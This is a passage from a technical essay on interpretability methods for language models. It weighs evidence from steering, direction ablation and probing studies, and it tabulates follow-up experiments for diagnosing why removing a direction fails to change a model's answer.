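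Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as formality. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They attribute this to most of a random vector lying in a subspace that barely affects the outputs, and they estimate that this subspace contains more than 80% of the dimensions in both models.

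The evidence for such a large region is weak. The added vectors had length one, which may be small compared with the steering vector. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, Qwen's logits moved 85% to 105% as much as they did under steering, and Llama's moved 54% to 84% as much. They estimated the region's size by counting the dimensions along which activations hardly vary, but changes along those dimensions may still affect the output. The estimate also used only 200 prompts. With one vector per prompt, the activations can vary along at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% of the dimensions would look empty in any model of that width.

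Ablation can distinguish some directions that steering can't, because the amount removed depends on what the ablated vectors contain. Suppose $v$ and $v_0$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the outputs ignore $v_0$, and the ablated vectors have no component along $v_0$. Adding $v + v_0$ then has the same effect as adding $v$, but removing the direction $(v + v_0)/\sqrt{2}$ has only half the effect of removing $v$. The toy network shows that this difference doesn't always help.

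An ablation shows that removing a particular direction, at particular layers and token positions, changes the answer. Removing other directions might change it too, so saying that the ablation has "located" the representation of specialist brands overstates the result.

### Readable, used, and at what depth

A direction that reveals a property perfectly may have little influence on the output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things, but the model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

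Galeone and colleagues built one detection direction from group means and another from the output matrix. Adding the first made the model refuse less often, the opposite of what they wanted. Removing the second at a late layer barely changed the probability of "Nor", the model's next token for the Norlandia question.

This single example doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. Both directions separated real from fake almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Removing one would leave the other nearly intact, so the null result could also come from redundancy.

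Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between directions could predict an ablation's effect, and rejected it as a predictor. The cosine between the second detection direction and a direction for refusing was 0.12, which seems to explain why detection didn't lead to refusal. But a single direction completely controlled whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks, and a detector built separately from activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction too.

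Whether an edit works also depends on its layer and token position. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 144 prompts that asked which month comes a given number of months after another. Shifting the vector at the starting month's token towards the average for a different month changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the vector at the last token towards the average for a different answer worked mainly in the last third.

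These edits added or replaced information, but removal probably has the same limits. Removing a direction at "running" in layer 28 of 32 may do nothing because the final position has already received the relevant information. The same removal in layer 8 might change the answer.

Haim and McNamee also changed the vectors' length and direction separately. Changing only the length failed at every layer, while changing only the direction at the last token still worked in the late layers. This suggests that when a removal in a late layer changes the top-scoring token, it is usually not because the vector got shorter.

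### Matching the test to the failure

Each of these failures calls for a different follow-up experiment.

| Possible failure | Follow-up experiment | Result that points to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers write the information back | Remove the direction at one layer, then at that layer and all later ones | Only the longer removal changes the answer |
| Later blocks compensate | Repeat the removal with later blocks held at their original outputs | The effect becomes larger |
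| The information has another form | Train new probes on the vectors after removal, including a nonlinear one | A new probe still reads the property |
| Zero is an unnatural value | Swap in the value from another prompt with the same property | Zero changes the answer, but the swap doesn't |
| The direction carries several features | Swap values between prompts that differ in only one feature | The answer follows a different feature from the one in the hypothesis |
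| The direction is upstream | Remove it, then add back the original amount of a later direction | The original answer returns |
| Interpretability illusion | Swap all the values at that location | The direction alone changes the answer, but the full swap doesn't |
| The direction fits accidents of the data | Fit it again on new prompts and brands | The effect disappears |

Adding a direction back is informative only at a later point than the removal, because adding it back at the same point just undoes the subtraction. To test whether a "running" direction at layer 8 acts through a "specialist brand" direction at layer 20, the researcher first records the amount of the second direction, $h_{20}\cdot v$, in an ordinary run. The researcher then runs the model again, removing "running" at layer 8 and restoring "specialist brand" to its recorded amount at layer 20. If "Brooks" recovers most of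 its probability, much of the effect of "running" passed through the later direction. As a placebo, the researcher restores the same amount along a random direction instead.

The counterfactual ablation described earlier swaps the direction's value between matched prompts. One prompt might ask for a shoe from a small specialist firm and the other for a shoe from a large general one. If the direction carries this distinction, the swap should move the first prompt's answer towards the second's. This is a stronger prediction than a fall in the probability of "Brooks", which general damage could also cause. But although each swapped value occurs naturally, its combination with the rest of the vector may not.

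Refitting the direction on new data can expose an accidental association, such as a "specialist brand" direction that really represents "marathon", but it doesn't expose an interpretability illusion. Makelov and colleagues tested their feed-forward direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, and the misleading effect was still there.
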